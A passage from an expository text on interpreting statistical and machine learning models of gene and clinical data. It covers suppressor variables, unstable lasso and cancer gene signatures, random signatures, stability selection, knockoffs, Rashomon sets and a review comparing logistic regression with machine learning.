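Each entry of a is the covariance of one feature with the output, divided by the variance of the output. In the two-gene example, the output equals y. Suppose y has a variance of 1 and is independent of n. Gene 1 is y + n, so its covariance with the output is 1. Gene 2 is n, so its covariance with the output is 0. The pattern is therefore 1 for gene 1 and 0 for gene 2, although their weights were 1 and −1.

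Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distracting signal 60% and noise 30%. They knew which sensors contained the signal, so they could correlate the true pattern with what each method found. The weights of a logistic regression without a penalty had a correlation of 0.44 with the truth. A lasso penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, while the activation patterns from all the models had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

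Sparsity didn't solve the problem, and the lasso did worse than ridge regression. All three regressions put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid where there was no signal. These weights recurred across datasets and would have passed a significance test, so repeating the study would not have shown that they were spurious.

The correction discards information about how the features work together. For an ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the outcome, which a researcher could calculate one gene at a time without fitting a model. The pattern shows which features vary with the outcome, but it can't separate a gene that drives the disease from one that merely rises and falls with it. Weights and patterns agree only if the features are uncorrelated, which is rare for genes.

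Black boxes have the same problem. The 2024 paper lists eleven explanation methods that can give importance to suppressors, including Breiman's method of shuffling one variable at a time and the widely used SHAP and LIME. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives this result for the shuffling method with two correlated features, an informative one and a suppressor. The informative feature always scores higher, but the suppressor's score is not zero.

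Tests of faithfulness don't catch the error because they only check whether an explanation matches the model. Removing gene 2 makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that scores it highly will look faithful. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing something about how the data arose. They extend this to additive models, though they grant that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate.

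### Near-duplicate genes

A gene's absence from a model is no easier to interpret. A short calculation shows that a small difference between two similar genes can decide which one the lasso drops.

Suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.99 with each other. In one sample, A has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and B has a correlation of 0.49. All three variables are standardised, and the lasso's penalty strength, λ, is 0.20. The lasso gives A a coefficient of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. This accounts for 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.30 of B's 0.49 correlation with the outcome, which leaves 0.19. Because 0.19 is less than λ, the lasso gives B a coefficient of zero.

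If B has the stronger correlation in the next sample, B gets the 0.30 and A gets zero. With 200 people, chance typically shifts the difference between the two correlations by about 0.01, which is enough to reverse their order. If A drives the disease and B only follows A, the lasso will sometimes select B and leave out A, with hardly any change in the AUC.

For this reason, Schlüter and Schönhuth (2026), in *Retracing the Process of Translation*, used ridge regression instead of the lasso to find which genes' activity predicts the amount of each of 8,423 proteins in 940 cancer cell lines. They also needed short lists of genes, so they added one gene at a time for as long as the predictions improved. They ran this ten times for each protein, changing only the random seed used to divide the data for cross-validation.

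The lists still varied greatly. For a typical protein, 173 genes appeared in at least one of the ten lists. Only about half the proteins had a gene that appeared in all ten, and those typically had two. The ten runs used the same cell lines and the same method, so new samples would probably have produced more variation.

### Unstable cancer signatures

Cancer researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when they began to publish signatures, sets of genes whose activity predicts how a patient will fare. The best known came from van 't Veer and colleagues in 2002. They studied 78 patients with breast cancer and ranked genes by how strongly their activity correlated with the cancer spreading within five years. They then built a predictor from the top 70 genes and tested it on 19 other patients.

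Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, reanalysed this study and six other large ones. Their *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (2007) gives more detail on the breast cancer results. For that study, they drew 78 of the 97 patients at random 500 times, each time listing the 50 genes most correlated with the outcome. Across the 500 lists, 564 different genes appeared at least once. Only 14 of the 70 published genes appeared in more than half the lists, as did 10 genes that van 't Veer and colleagues had not chosen. The predictions were also less accurate than the original papers had reported. Ioannidis's comment on the reanalysis, *Microarrays and molecular research* (2005), notes that five of the seven studies predicted outcomes no better than chance.

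The method scored each gene separately and kept the best ones, without using a lasso. This is about as simple as gene selection gets, but the list still depended on which patients happened to be in the sample.

Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, worked out why. They used the same data and method as van 't Veer and colleagues, so differences in equipment or analysis could not explain the results. Of 5,852 genes, 1,234 were related to survival, allowing for about 10% false positives. The top 70 genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 with the outcome, but with only 77 patients, a gene's correlation varied by about 0.1 from one sample of patients to another. A gene could therefore fall hundreds of places in the ranking by chance.

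Across repeated draws of 77 of the 96 patients, two top-70 gene lists shared 33.7 genes on average, even though any two draws had at least 58 patients in common. Drawing with replacement, to imitate independent groups of patients, reduced the overlap to 12.2 genes.

Ein-Dor and colleagues then skipped the top 70 genes and built predictors from lower-ranked sets. Seven of these predicted as well as the original, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. Several of the lower-ranked genes already had known roles in cancer. They concluded that researchers looking for drug targets should choose from the much longer list of genes related to survival, rather than treat the top 70 as the main candidates.

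Gene lists from different studies overlap more as the number of patients grows, but the improvement is slow. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients each for half the genes on their lists to match. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, checked this with 1,372 samples pooled from eight datasets. With 600 samples per signature, the average overlap was still below 17%. But with only 300 samples, the different signatures already gave the same prediction for about 95% of patients.

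Kim's result explains how a signature can be useful in the clinic but nearly useless for understanding biology. The 70-gene signature kept some predictive value in new patients. In a later study of 307 women, it gave a high-risk result to 90% of those whose cancer spread, but also to 58% of those whose cancer did not.

### Random signatures

If so many genes predict survival, we learn little about a process when the signature meant to represent it also predicts survival. Many cancer studies identified a process in cells or mice, such as wound healing, found genes whose activity changes with it, and showed that these genes predict survival in patients. They then concluded that the process matters in human cancer.

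Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested three published gene expression signatures of processes that have nothing to do with cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of cells in the skin, and social defeat in the brains of mice. All three significantly predicted survival in 295 breast cancer patients.

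Next they compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random signatures of the same size. Of the 47, 28 did not do significantly better than the random signatures, and 11 did worse than the typical random signature. More than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival, as were about one in four single genes.

The cause was mostly the rate at which tumour cells divide. Fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous, and cell division affects the activity of a large share of the genome. Venet and colleagues measured the division rate using genes whose activity follows that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA, across healthy tissues. In the tumours, 58% of genes were correlated with this measure. After they removed its influence from the data, most signatures lost nearly all their predictive power. Earlier researchers had tried to rule out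 cell division by deleting known cell-division genes from a signature, but this was not enough because so many other genes also correlate with cell division.

Wound healing may still be relevant to breast cancer, but the survival data can't show whether it is, because almost any set of genes would have passed the same test. Venet and colleagues recommend comparing a signature with random signatures of the same size.

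The size of the problem depends on the disease and the data. In a second group of breast cancer patients, fewer genes predicted survival, although most of the published signatures still failed to beat the best 5% of random ones. For pancreatic cancer, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a search of more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted survival in each of three patient groups, and none of those predicted it in a fourth.

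### Deleting the most important genes

Bradley Efron, one of the statisticians who replied to Breiman in 2001, tested a black box in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020). He fitted a random forest to the activity of 6,033 genes in 100 men, 50 of whom had prostate cancer. The forest almost perfectly classified men it had not been trained on, and it gave each gene an importance score.

Efron deleted the highest-scoring genes and refitted the forest. The number of errors barely changed, even after he removed 100 or more genes. The high scores therefore don't show that these genes are the key to prostate cancer. Many genes are weakly related to the disease, and a forest can reach nearly the same accuracy with many different combinations of them.

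The test doesn't show that the deleted genes are unimportant in the body. If one of them caused the cancer and hundreds of other genes responded to it, deleting the cause would leave its effects in the data, and the predictions would still be accurate. An importance score measures how much one fitted model uses a gene, and another model may predict well without it. Breiman's two interchangeable variables in the hepatitis data are a smaller example.

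### The Table 2 fallacy

Even a coefficient that stays the same in every sample is not necessarily the effect of changing a gene. The epidemiologists Westreich and Greenland named a common form of mistaking coefficients for effects in *The Table 2 Fallacy* (2013). The first table of a medical paper usually describes the patients, and the second often lists the coefficients of a regression with many variables. Readers tend to interpret each coefficient as the effect of its variable on the disease, with the others held constant.

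A set of variables that is right for estimating one effect can be wrong for estimating another. Suppose that gene C switches on gene D, D raises the risk of a disease, and C affects the disease only through D. Each unit of C adds one unit of D on average, and each unit of D adds 0.5 to the log of the risk. In a regression on C alone, C has a coefficient of about 0.5. In a regression on both genes, D has a coefficient of 0.5 and C has a coefficient of zero, because C adds no information once D is known.

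Both regressions are correct. In Westreich and Greenland's terms, the first estimates the total effect of C, and the second estimates its direct effect, the part that does not pass through D. A drug that lowered C by one unit would lower the log of the risk by 0.5, but someone reading only the larger model would expect the drug to have no effect. The lasso would normally drop C.

Adjusting for more variables can also create an association that was not there, as in the suppressor example. Gene 2 is independent of the disease, but among people with the same reading for gene 1, those with more of the disturbance must have less of the disease signal. Epidemiologists call gene 1 a collider because two separate influences affect it. A regression that includes every available gene will adjust for many colliders and intermediate steps without anyone noticing.

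Decision trees raise the same difficulty, because a split on a gene may sit below splits on variables that the gene affects. To interpret a coefficient or a split as an effect, researchers must know from experiments or earlier work which variables affect which. They need this knowledge just as much to interpret explanations of black-box models, because an attribution also describes what one feature adds to the others in the model.

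### Epigenetic clocks

Models that predict age from DNA show how far accuracy and biological meaning can diverge. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA, and at some sites the share of cells with a tag changes with age. *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types* (Horvath, 2013) used an elastic net to predict age from 21,369 such sites in about 8,000 samples. The model kept 353 of the sites. In data not used to fit it, half its predictions were within 3.6 years of the true age, across tissues as different as blood and brain.

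By the standards of this field, Horvath's clock is a successful simple model. It is a weighted sum that leaves out more than 98% of the sites and works in new data, but biologists still disagree about what it measures. Another clock from the same year, by Hannum and colleagues, used 71 sites in blood and shared only a handful with Horvath's.

People whose age as predicted by the clock is higher than their real age die somewhat earlier on average, so many researchers interpret the difference as a sign of faster ageing. But the clock is trained only to predict real age, and a perfect clock would show no difference. In *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues and its implication for biological ageing*, Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019) found that the link with mortality weakened as larger training sets made the clocks more accurate.

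In *Causality-enriched epigenetic age uncouples damage and adaptation*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined whether the selected sites help to cause ageing. They used inherited genetic differences that affect methylation as a kind of natural experiment, since people's genes are fixed before they age, and identified sites that may influence ageing-related traits. The existing clocks contained no more of these sites than expected by chance.

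Their method assumes, among other things, that the inherited differences affect ageing only through methylation. But if they are right, the coefficients describe changes that accompany ageing, and a drug that reset the 353 sites might lower the clock's age estimate without reversing ageing.

### A three-question tree for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published one of the most readable models in medicine, in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. They started with blood tests from 375 patients in Wuhan, 174 of whom died. An ensemble of trees ranked the tests by importance, and the three best went into a single decision tree:

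1. If lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release, is below 365 units per litre, predict survival.
2. Otherwise, if C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is below 41.2 milligrams per litre, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, and death if they don't.

The tree was right for more than 90% of another 110 patients from Wuhan. Anyone can apply it by hand, and its three tests make medical sense because tissue damage, inflammation and a shortage of lymphocytes are typical of severe COVID-19.

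In 2021, groups in New York, the Netherlands and France tested the tree on their own patients, and it did much worse. Barish and colleagues reported the New York result in *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model for patients with COVID-19*. The French group, Dupuis and colleagues, tested it in intensive care, where most patients have abnormal blood tests whether or not they survive.

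The way the tree was built probably explains this. Yan and colleagues trained it on each patient's last blood sample, which for many was taken shortly before they died or went home. By then, LDH mostly reflects how much damage the disease has done. A doctor needs a prediction on admission, when LDH differs less between patients who will die and those who will survive. Almost half the Wuhan patients had died, a far higher share than in most hospitals, so a threshold that suited them would raise more false alarms elsewhere.

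Readers can't see any of this in the three questions. Because the questions are plausible, the tree may even have been harder to doubt than the pneumonia model, where a strange result for asthma revealed the problem. The tree also doesn't identify a target for treatment, since removing LDH from the blood would not save the dying cells it leaks from.

### Stability selection

Researchers have several ways to check a model before they interpret it. The simplest deals with unstable lists. In *Stability selection* (2010), the statisticians Meinshausen and Bühlmann turned the experiment that embarrassed the cancer signatures into a method of choosing genes:

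1. Draw a random half of the samples.
2. Run the lasso on that half and note which genes it selects.
3. Repeat this 100 times or more with new random halves.
4. Keep the genes that the lasso selected in a large share of the runs, such as 75%.

The method comes with a limit on errors. If the lasso selects q genes per run on average, out of p genes in total, and the required share is π, then under certain assumptions the expected number of irrelevant genes on the final list is at most

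q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 20,000 genes, 50 selections per run and a required share of 75%, this gives 2,500 / 10,000, or 0.25, so on average at most one list in four would contain a false gene. The main assumption is that all irrelevant genes are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some of them are correlated with relevant ones.

Near-duplicates can both be missing from the final list. If the lasso picks gene A in half the runs and gene B in the other half, neither reaches 75%, although every run selected one of them. Suppressors may well pass the threshold, since their weights can be as stable as any others.

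Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, applied a related check to a rule that uses seven yes-or-no variables to identify children who probably don't need a CT scan after a blow to the abdomen. They fitted several other kinds of model to the original data, from 12,044 children, and looked for variables that were important in all the good ones. Three of the rule's seven variables were important in all of them: signs of injury on the abdominal wall, reduced consciousness and a tender abdomen.

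Among 2,188 children from other hospitals, the three stable variables alone identified 60 of the 62 who needed urgent treatment, as many as the full rule. The other four variables had helped in the original data, where the rule would have missed 11 more children without them. The check also gave some indication of how whole models would perform on new data. Between the development data and the validation data from the same hospitals, the share of injured children identified by a CART tree fell from 95% to 84%, and the share identified by a version of the random forest fell from 98% to 71%.

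*Toward trustworthy artificial intelligence in multi-omics* (Vo and Le, 2026), a review of models that combine several kinds of molecular data, notes that most studies report accuracy without testing stability.

### Knockoffs

Stability selection asks whether a gene would be chosen again. Knockoffs ask whether the gene does better than a fake gene that resembles it. Barber and Candès introduced the method in 2015, and Candès, Fan and colleagues (2018) extended it in *Panning for gold* to data with more features than samples. It works as follows:

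1. For each gene, generate an artificial copy, the knockoff, without using the diagnoses. The copies must have the same correlations with one another as the real genes have, and each must have the same correlation with every other real gene as its original does.
2. Fit one model, such as a lasso, to the real genes and the knockoffs together.
3. For each gene, subtract the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the real gene's coefficient.
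4. Choose a margin and keep the genes that beat their knockoffs by at least that much.

A gene that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of genes that lose by at least a given margin therefore estimates how many won by that margin by chance. Suppose 40 genes win by at least 0.05 and 3 lose by at least 0.05. The method estimates the share of false discoveries among the winners as (1 + 3) / 40, or 10%. Researchers choose the share they will accept, then use the smallest margin that keeps the estimate at or below it.

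The comparison also works with importance scores from a random forest, so it can check a black box as well as a linear model. Its weak point is generating good copies, which requires knowing how the genes vary together. That is hard to estimate for 20,000 genes from 200 samples. If two genes are nearly identical, the knockoff of each is nearly identical to its original, and neither gene can score clearly higher than its knockoff.

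A gene that passes provides information about the disease that the other measured genes don't. The test would remove gene B from the list if B only follows A and the study has measured A accurately. But a suppressor passes, because it adds information once gene 1 is in the model. A gene that responds to the disease also passes, as does one that follows a cause nobody measured.

### Silencing genes in heart cells

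Changing a gene and observing the effect can settle questions that these statistical checks leave open. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) went from tree splits to such an experiment in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*. They studied enlargement of the heart's main pumping chamber, which can lead to heart failure, and looked for epistasis, in which the joint effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

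The researchers first used a neural network to measure the mass of the chamber in heart scans of 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They then trained a series of random forests to distinguish people with a high mass from people with a low one by their genetic variants, with each forest favouring the variants most useful in the one before. If two variants interact, splitting on one makes a later split on the other more useful, so the two should often occur on the same path in a tree. The researchers searched the trees for such combinations and kept those that recurred when they resampled the data.

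No one could read the forests as a whole, but the recurring paths gave a short list of candidates. Several involved variants near CCDC141, a gene that earlier work had linked to the heart but whose role there was poorly understood. Its partners included TTN, which codes for a large protein that makes heart muscle elastic, and IGF1R, which codes for a receptor involved in growth.

Variants predict heart mass only weakly, and a recurring pair of splits could still come from correlated variants or from how the researchers divided people into high and low heart mass. The team therefore grew human heart muscle cells from stem cells and silenced the genes with short pieces of RNA, first one at a time and then in pairs. If two genes act independently, silencing both should change cell size by the sum of the two separate changes. Silencing CCDC141 with either TTN or IGF1R produced a change that differed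 from this sum.

The experiment shows that these genes jointly affect the size of heart cells in a dish. It doesn't prove that the interaction matters much in a living heart, or that the variants in the UK Biobank participants act through the same genes, since a variant can influence a gene some distance away.

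## Why a simple model can match a complex one

Restricting a model to a short equation or a small tree can't improve its fit to the training data, because a more flexible model could always reproduce the simpler one. The third premise of the argument for simple models, that the restriction reduces accuracy only slightly, therefore depends on predictions for new patients, which flexibility can make worse.

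### Bias and variance

When a model predicts a number, its expected squared error on new cases is the sum of three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in the outcome that the features don't determine. If a model were refitted on many different samples of patients, its bias would be the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance would be how much its predictions differed from one sample to the next. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has high bias, and a model with a free weight for every gene has high variance.

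In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the predictions averages σ²p/n over the patients in the sample, where σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the number of genes and n is the number of patients. With 200 patients, this adds 4% to the noise variance for a model of 8 genes chosen in advance, and 50% for a model of 100 genes. The smaller model can therefore miss much of the signal and still predict better. With 200 genes, the regression fits every outcome in the training data exactly, including the noise.

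Fitting noise in the training data makes a model less accurate on new patients. Suppose that people with high activity of gene A are ill and people with low activity are healthy, except that chance reverses the diagnosis in 20% of people. A rule that uses only gene A is right for 80% of people, and no model can do better on new patients. A flexible model could instead memorise all 200 training patients and give each new person the diagnosis of the most similar one, which would make it right for every training patient. But even if the most similar patient always had the same level of gene A, the model would be wrong whenever chance had reversed exactly one of the two diagnoses. The probability of that is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, so its accuracy on new patients would be 68%. In practice, the other 19,999 genes would largely determine which patient was most similar, and the accuracy would be closer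 to 50%.

### Rudin's claim

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or a blood test value, not to image pixels. Rudin argues that when such data are well prepared, deep networks and large ensembles of trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Accuracy and interpretability may still conflict in a particular dataset.

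Rudin adds that reading a model can raise accuracy, because analysts can use what they learn from it to fix the data. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions, from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the team could discuss the logistic regressions with the power engineers, whose comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse.

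The pneumonia model also revealed a fault in its data, the heart rates recorded as zero. But in the New York project, no second team repaired the same data using an explained black box, so the project doesn't show that the readable model was necessary.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy where Rudin sees none. Breiman's simple models were probably only linear models, which are limited to straight lines, and CART trees, which lose accuracy by choosing splits greedily. Rudin also counts sparse additive models and optimised trees as simple, and says they are enough for most noisy problems. Rudin's claim is therefore about the best possible simple model, which may be difficult to find.

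### The Rashomon set

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the data is within a margin θ of the lowest in the class:

R(F, θ) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ}

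Suppose F contains all decision trees with up to four questions, and the best of them misclassifies 40 of the 200 people, or 20%. With θ at 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every such tree that misclassifies 42 people or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

Rashomon ratio = number of models in R(F, θ) / number of models in F

If 500 of a million trees qualify, the ratio is 0.05%. For models with continuous weights, volumes replace the counts.

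In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) use the ratio of good models to all models in a complex class to argue that an accurate simple model is likely to exist, even if no one has searched for one yet. If many of the models are good, some of the good ones may be simple. Their most concrete theorem assumes that the simple class is a random sample from the complex one. If the sample has 100,000 models, good models need to make up only 0.0053% of the complex class for the simple class to match its accuracy, within a small margin, with 99% probability.

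Simple models are not a random sample, as the paper acknowledges. A second theorem drops the assumption that they are, and instead requires that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that similar models have similar errors. These requirements already contain much of the conclusion.

They also compared five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on 38 public datasets, and estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling trees with seven levels. All five algorithms had similar accuracy on the datasets with the largest ratios. Even those ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷%, far below what the random-sample theorem requires for any simple class of realistic size, so the theorem can't explain the similar accuracy. Accuracies counted as similar could also differ by about 5 percentage points, roughly the gap between logistic regression and the random forest in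 Breiman's hepatitis data.

The experiment suggests an easy check, which is to compare several different algorithms on new data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. If the complex algorithms do clearly better, there is less reason to expect a simple model to match them.

### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer a reason why simple models so often do well on medical and criminal justice data. Their argument has four steps:

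1. Noise in the labels, meaning the recorded outcomes, raises the variance of the loss.
2. Higher variance worsens generalisation, so models do worse on new data than on the training data.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is good.

They prove the first step for classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, a model with error rate e has a loss variance of e(1 − e). When chance flips each label with probability ρ, the error rate becomes (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ. If e and ρ are both 10%, the error rate rises to 18% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.15. The variance also rises when some groups have noisier labels than others.

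For the second step, they prove a limit on how far a model's true error can exceed its training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ))

Here |R| is the number of models whose error in the whole population is close to the best, σ² is the largest loss variance among them, and n is the number of cases. With 200 patients, 1,000 such models and δ at 5%, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.15 increases the limit from about 13 to 15 percentage points. A higher limit allows a larger gap but doesn't prove one exists. The limit also shrinks as n grows, so a large study may support a complex model even if its labels are as noisy as a small study's.

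The third step describes what a sensible analyst would do, and experiments support it. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in four datasets, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened, and cross-validation selected shallower CART trees.

They prove the fourth step for trees in which every branch has the same length and every question has a yes-or-no answer. The proof assumes that each leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. Under these conditions, each extra level adds bad trees faster than good ones. Beyond this case, they rely mostly on calculations for 19 datasets, in which the ratio fell as trees grew from one level to seven and as linear models went from one non-zero coefficient to four. They also have a separate proof for ridge regression, where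 random noise in the features acts like a stronger penalty and so increases the ratio.

In the fourth step, a model counts as good if it performs nearly as well as the best model in the simpler class, even if every model in that class is poor. The claim that a simple model matches a complex one therefore depends on the third step, where cross-validation has to show that the simpler class predicts at least as well as the complex one.

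### How much simpler

The 2023 argument doesn't say how much simplification a given amount of noise allows. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, answer this for models that minimise the misclassification rate plus a penalty λ on complexity. On average, noisy labels turn an error rate e into (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ. The added ρ is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ shows that fitting noisy data with penalty λ selects the same model as fitting clean data with the penalty

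λ / (1 − 2ρ)

If random noise flips a quarter of the diagnoses, the effective penalty on each leaf doubles. With a penalty λ of 0.01, an extra leaf in a tree for 200 people would have to get more than four additional clean diagnoses right, instead of more than two. In experiments on recidivism and credit data, the best trees had fewer leaves as researchers added noise, about as the formula predicts.

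The result holds for any class of models and any measure of complexity, but it concerns the average over all the ways chance could flip the labels. A study has only one set of labels, and Boner and colleagues note that in a small sample, the best model for that set may differ from the one in the theorem.

### Where the argument stops

None of these results guarantees that a particular dataset has an accurate simple model. In the earlier example where people fall ill if exactly one of two genes is active, a logistic regression on the two genes would do no better than chance, whether the diagnoses were noisy or clean. A small decision tree would capture the pattern. Noise narrows the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, but the chosen class of simple models must still be able to represent the pattern.

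The theory also has a limited domain. The proposals in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) are mainly for tabular data with noisy outcomes. Whether a patient's cancer will return within five years is noisy because much of what decides it hasn't happened yet. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate problems without this noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Some biological tasks, such as predicting how a cell will process a stretch of DNA, may be more like image recognition.

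Rudin says that complex networks haven't made noticeable progress on noisy problems because they can't, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. Noise limits every model's accuracy, but it can hide a complicated pattern that enough data can reveal. Omics data also typically have many more features than the data behind these results. Most of the 38 datasets in the 2022 experiment had between 15 and 25. The next three sections compare simple and complex models on clinical and molecular data.

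### Equally good models with different genes

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find an accurate model that is readable, but harder to tell which genes matter. D'Amour (2021) stresses in *Revisiting Rashomon* that models with indistinguishable accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways.

The noise that makes simple models competitive also makes genes harder to tell apart. Boner and colleagues prove that label noise weakens good features faster than poor ones. In a large study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, flipping 20% of the diagnoses lowers one gene's AUC from 0.90 to about 0.74 and a weaker gene's from 0.80 to about 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so more genes predict nearly as well as the best one, and more models built from different genes perform about equally well.

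This is the theory behind the unstable cancer signatures, and newer methods have not solved the problem. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites work on the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour data, where different kinds of classifier reached similar accuracy with substantially different top genes. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one. However, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that many different combinations may also fit the data equally well.

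### Variable importance across the whole set

Another response is to measure a gene's importance in every good model. A researcher can apply Breiman's shuffling method to each model in the Rashomon set and report the lowest and highest scores. Every good model in the class relies on the gene if the lowest score is well above zero, and none does if the highest is near zero. Two near-duplicate genes would each range from about zero to a high score, because a good model can use either. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps every feature's importance in every good model, not only the extremes, which could show that one duplicate matters in just those models where the other doesn't.

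The range of a variable's importance across good models also varies with the data sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) from a dataset of 124 cases. The number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to over ten thousand. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good models didn't depend on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where all good models depended on it.

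This is consistent with a theorem in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which guarantees that models in the set remain in it after a few cases change, if the margin widens in proportion to the share of cases changed. The extra margin can be large compared with the original one. With 200 patients, changing two can shift any model's error by up to 1 percentage point in either direction, so a model within 1 point of the best might then be 3 points away. A bootstrap sample changes far more than two cases, so the guarantee would require a much wider margin.

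Donnelly and colleagues therefore average over samples as well as models:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the patients.
2. Find every model in the Rashomon set for that sample.
3. Calculate the gene's importance in each of these models.
4. For each possible value k, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most k.
5. Repeat this for many samples and average the shares.

The result is a distribution of importance for each gene. Suppose a gene has an importance of zero or less in 5% of the good models in one sample, 15% in a second and 10% in a third. The average is 10%, so the gene helps in 90% of good models, on average across samples. Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has.

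Applying the method to human T cells, the immune cells that HIV infects, showed which features went with high levels of HIV RNA. One was LINC00486, a gene that nobody had studied in connection with HIV, so it is now a candidate for experiments.

Donnelly and colleagues link the distribution to the process that generated the data by assuming that models whose errors match those of the true process also match it in the importance they give each variable. Near-duplicate genes can violate this assumption, because a model that uses only the duplicate has nearly the right errors but gives the real cause no importance. The scores also depend on how importance is measured. A measure that counts only the information unique to each gene would give both genes a low score, while one that ignores the overlap could give both a high score.

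Researchers must also be able to list the good models, which is possible only for some classes, such as sparse decision trees. They may not need the complete list. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the single best tree and the best 100 trees with rankings from at least 10,000 trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the "bank" dataset, τ was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. These trees have at most four levels. As with optimal trees, researchers studying 20,000 genes would have to select a subset first, and that selection could be as unstable as the cancer signatures were.

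## The accuracy cost in clinical data

If noise helps simple models come close to the accuracy of complex ones, simple models should do well on hospital records, which are usually tables with a few dozen columns and noisy outcomes such as death or readmission.

### The 2019 review

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome in patients. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 features. The studies gave 282 comparisons of AUC between a logistic regression and a machine learning model.

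A model with an AUC of 0.95 has less room to improve than one with an AUC of 0.65, so the reviewers compared the models on a scale that stretches differences near 1:

logit(AUC) = log(AUC / (1 − AUC))

The average difference in logit AUC between machine learning and logistic regression was 0.00 in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias. In the 137 at high risk of bias, machine learning scored 0.34 higher on average. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, a difference of 0.34 on the logit scale would give machine learning an AUC of 0.81.

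The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.00 runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so if logistic regression scored 0.75, machine learning could average anything from 0.71 to 0.78. The review also counted single decision trees, which are readable, as machine learning. These did worse than the other algorithms, so the average probably understates the performance of black boxes a little. Most of the neural networks were small, with one hidden layer, and the review excluded images, signals and omics data.

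### Where the bias comes from

Christodoulou and colleagues rated a comparison as low-risk only if it was clearly free of five faults:

- biased or poorly described validation
- selecting features from the data for one model but not the other
- treating continuous measurements differently, for instance by cutting age into ranges for one model only
- giving the two models different features to choose from
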